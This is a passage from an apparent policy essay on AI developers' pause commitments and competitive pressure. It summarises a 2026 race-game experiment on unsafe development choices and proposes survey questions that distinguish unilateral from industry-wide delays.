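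The largest change came in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally but now promises only to *consider* pausing, depending on its competitors. One of the institute's reviewers argued that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. In Anthropic's defence, it had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

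Yet Anthropic unilaterally paused some of its training that same summer. Delaying part of a training programme for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a model, so the pause doesn't contradict the company's weaker promise. But a researcher who had predicted its behaviour from that promise might have expected no pause.

### An experiment with an AI race

A person's choices may depend more on their rivals than on their own attitude to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online.

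In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 token, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 tokens, worth £2. Tied players split them.

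Players who won or tied could also lose everything they had earned in the game if they had chosen Unsafe. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose it half the time. Losers faced no such risk. The table shows the average earnings these rules imply for a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Choices | First player | Second player |
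|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 tokens | 59 tokens |
| First player Unsafe once, second always Safe | 103 tokens | 9 tokens |
| First player always Unsafe, second always Safe | 49 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Both always Unsafe | 27 tokens | 27 tokens |

Two careful players do much better than two reckless ones. But a player who makes a single unsafe choice against a careful opponent wins the race at a risk of only 6.7%. Each player therefore has a strong reason to make that choice, and even one who dislikes risk might do so.

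After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but the data didn't support this.

Before the race, each participant also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 tokens to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble they picked didn't significantly predict how often they chose Unsafe. In the fullest model, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of choosing Unsafe runs from about a third lower to a fifth higher for participants who picked the boldest gamble than for those who picked the most cautious one. That range excludes a large increase in the odds for bold gamblers. But one choice among six gambles is a crude measure of attitude to risk, and a better measure might have predicted more.

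The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. When the players were about level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). For people who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, the estimated odds were slightly lower when they were further behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

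The game also differs from AI development because only the reckless player could suffer from a setback. AI executives might be more careful when the danger is to everyone, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

### Asking about rivals explicitly

If a survey doesn't mention competitors, respondents have to imagine them. One engineer may picture a careful rival a year behind, while another pictures a reckless rival that has just taken the lead. Their thresholds could then differ widely even if they have the same preferences.

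The earlier consistency question avoids this by stating that competitors must adopt the same measure. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. Answers that assume a rule binding everyone could therefore be consistent and still overestimate what a developer would do alone. Anthropic also distinguishes between one company slowing down and the whole industry slowing down together, and says the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for slowing down together.

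A survey could ask for the threshold at each cost twice, once if all rivals must adopt the measure and once if none do. An executive might accept a four-week delay for 0.2 points of risk reduction in the first case but require 0.8 points in the second. Knowing this difference would help a government considering a binding rule, because the executive would accept the delay for a quarter of the benefit if everyone else had to wait too. The question should also state the nearest rival's most recent decision, because the opponent's last move predicted choices in the race experiment. Both versions should promise the same reduction in *total* risk.

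To compare such answers with behaviour, researchers need companies to record how much they expect a delay to reduce risk before they decide whether to accept it. If executives say they would accept a two-week delay for a 0.3-point reduction when rivals carry on, but the company later rejects such a delay despite expecting a 0.5-point reduction, their answers overstated their willingness to delay. A record made afterwards would be much less convincing, because a company that has already paused has a strong incentive to believe that the pause worked.
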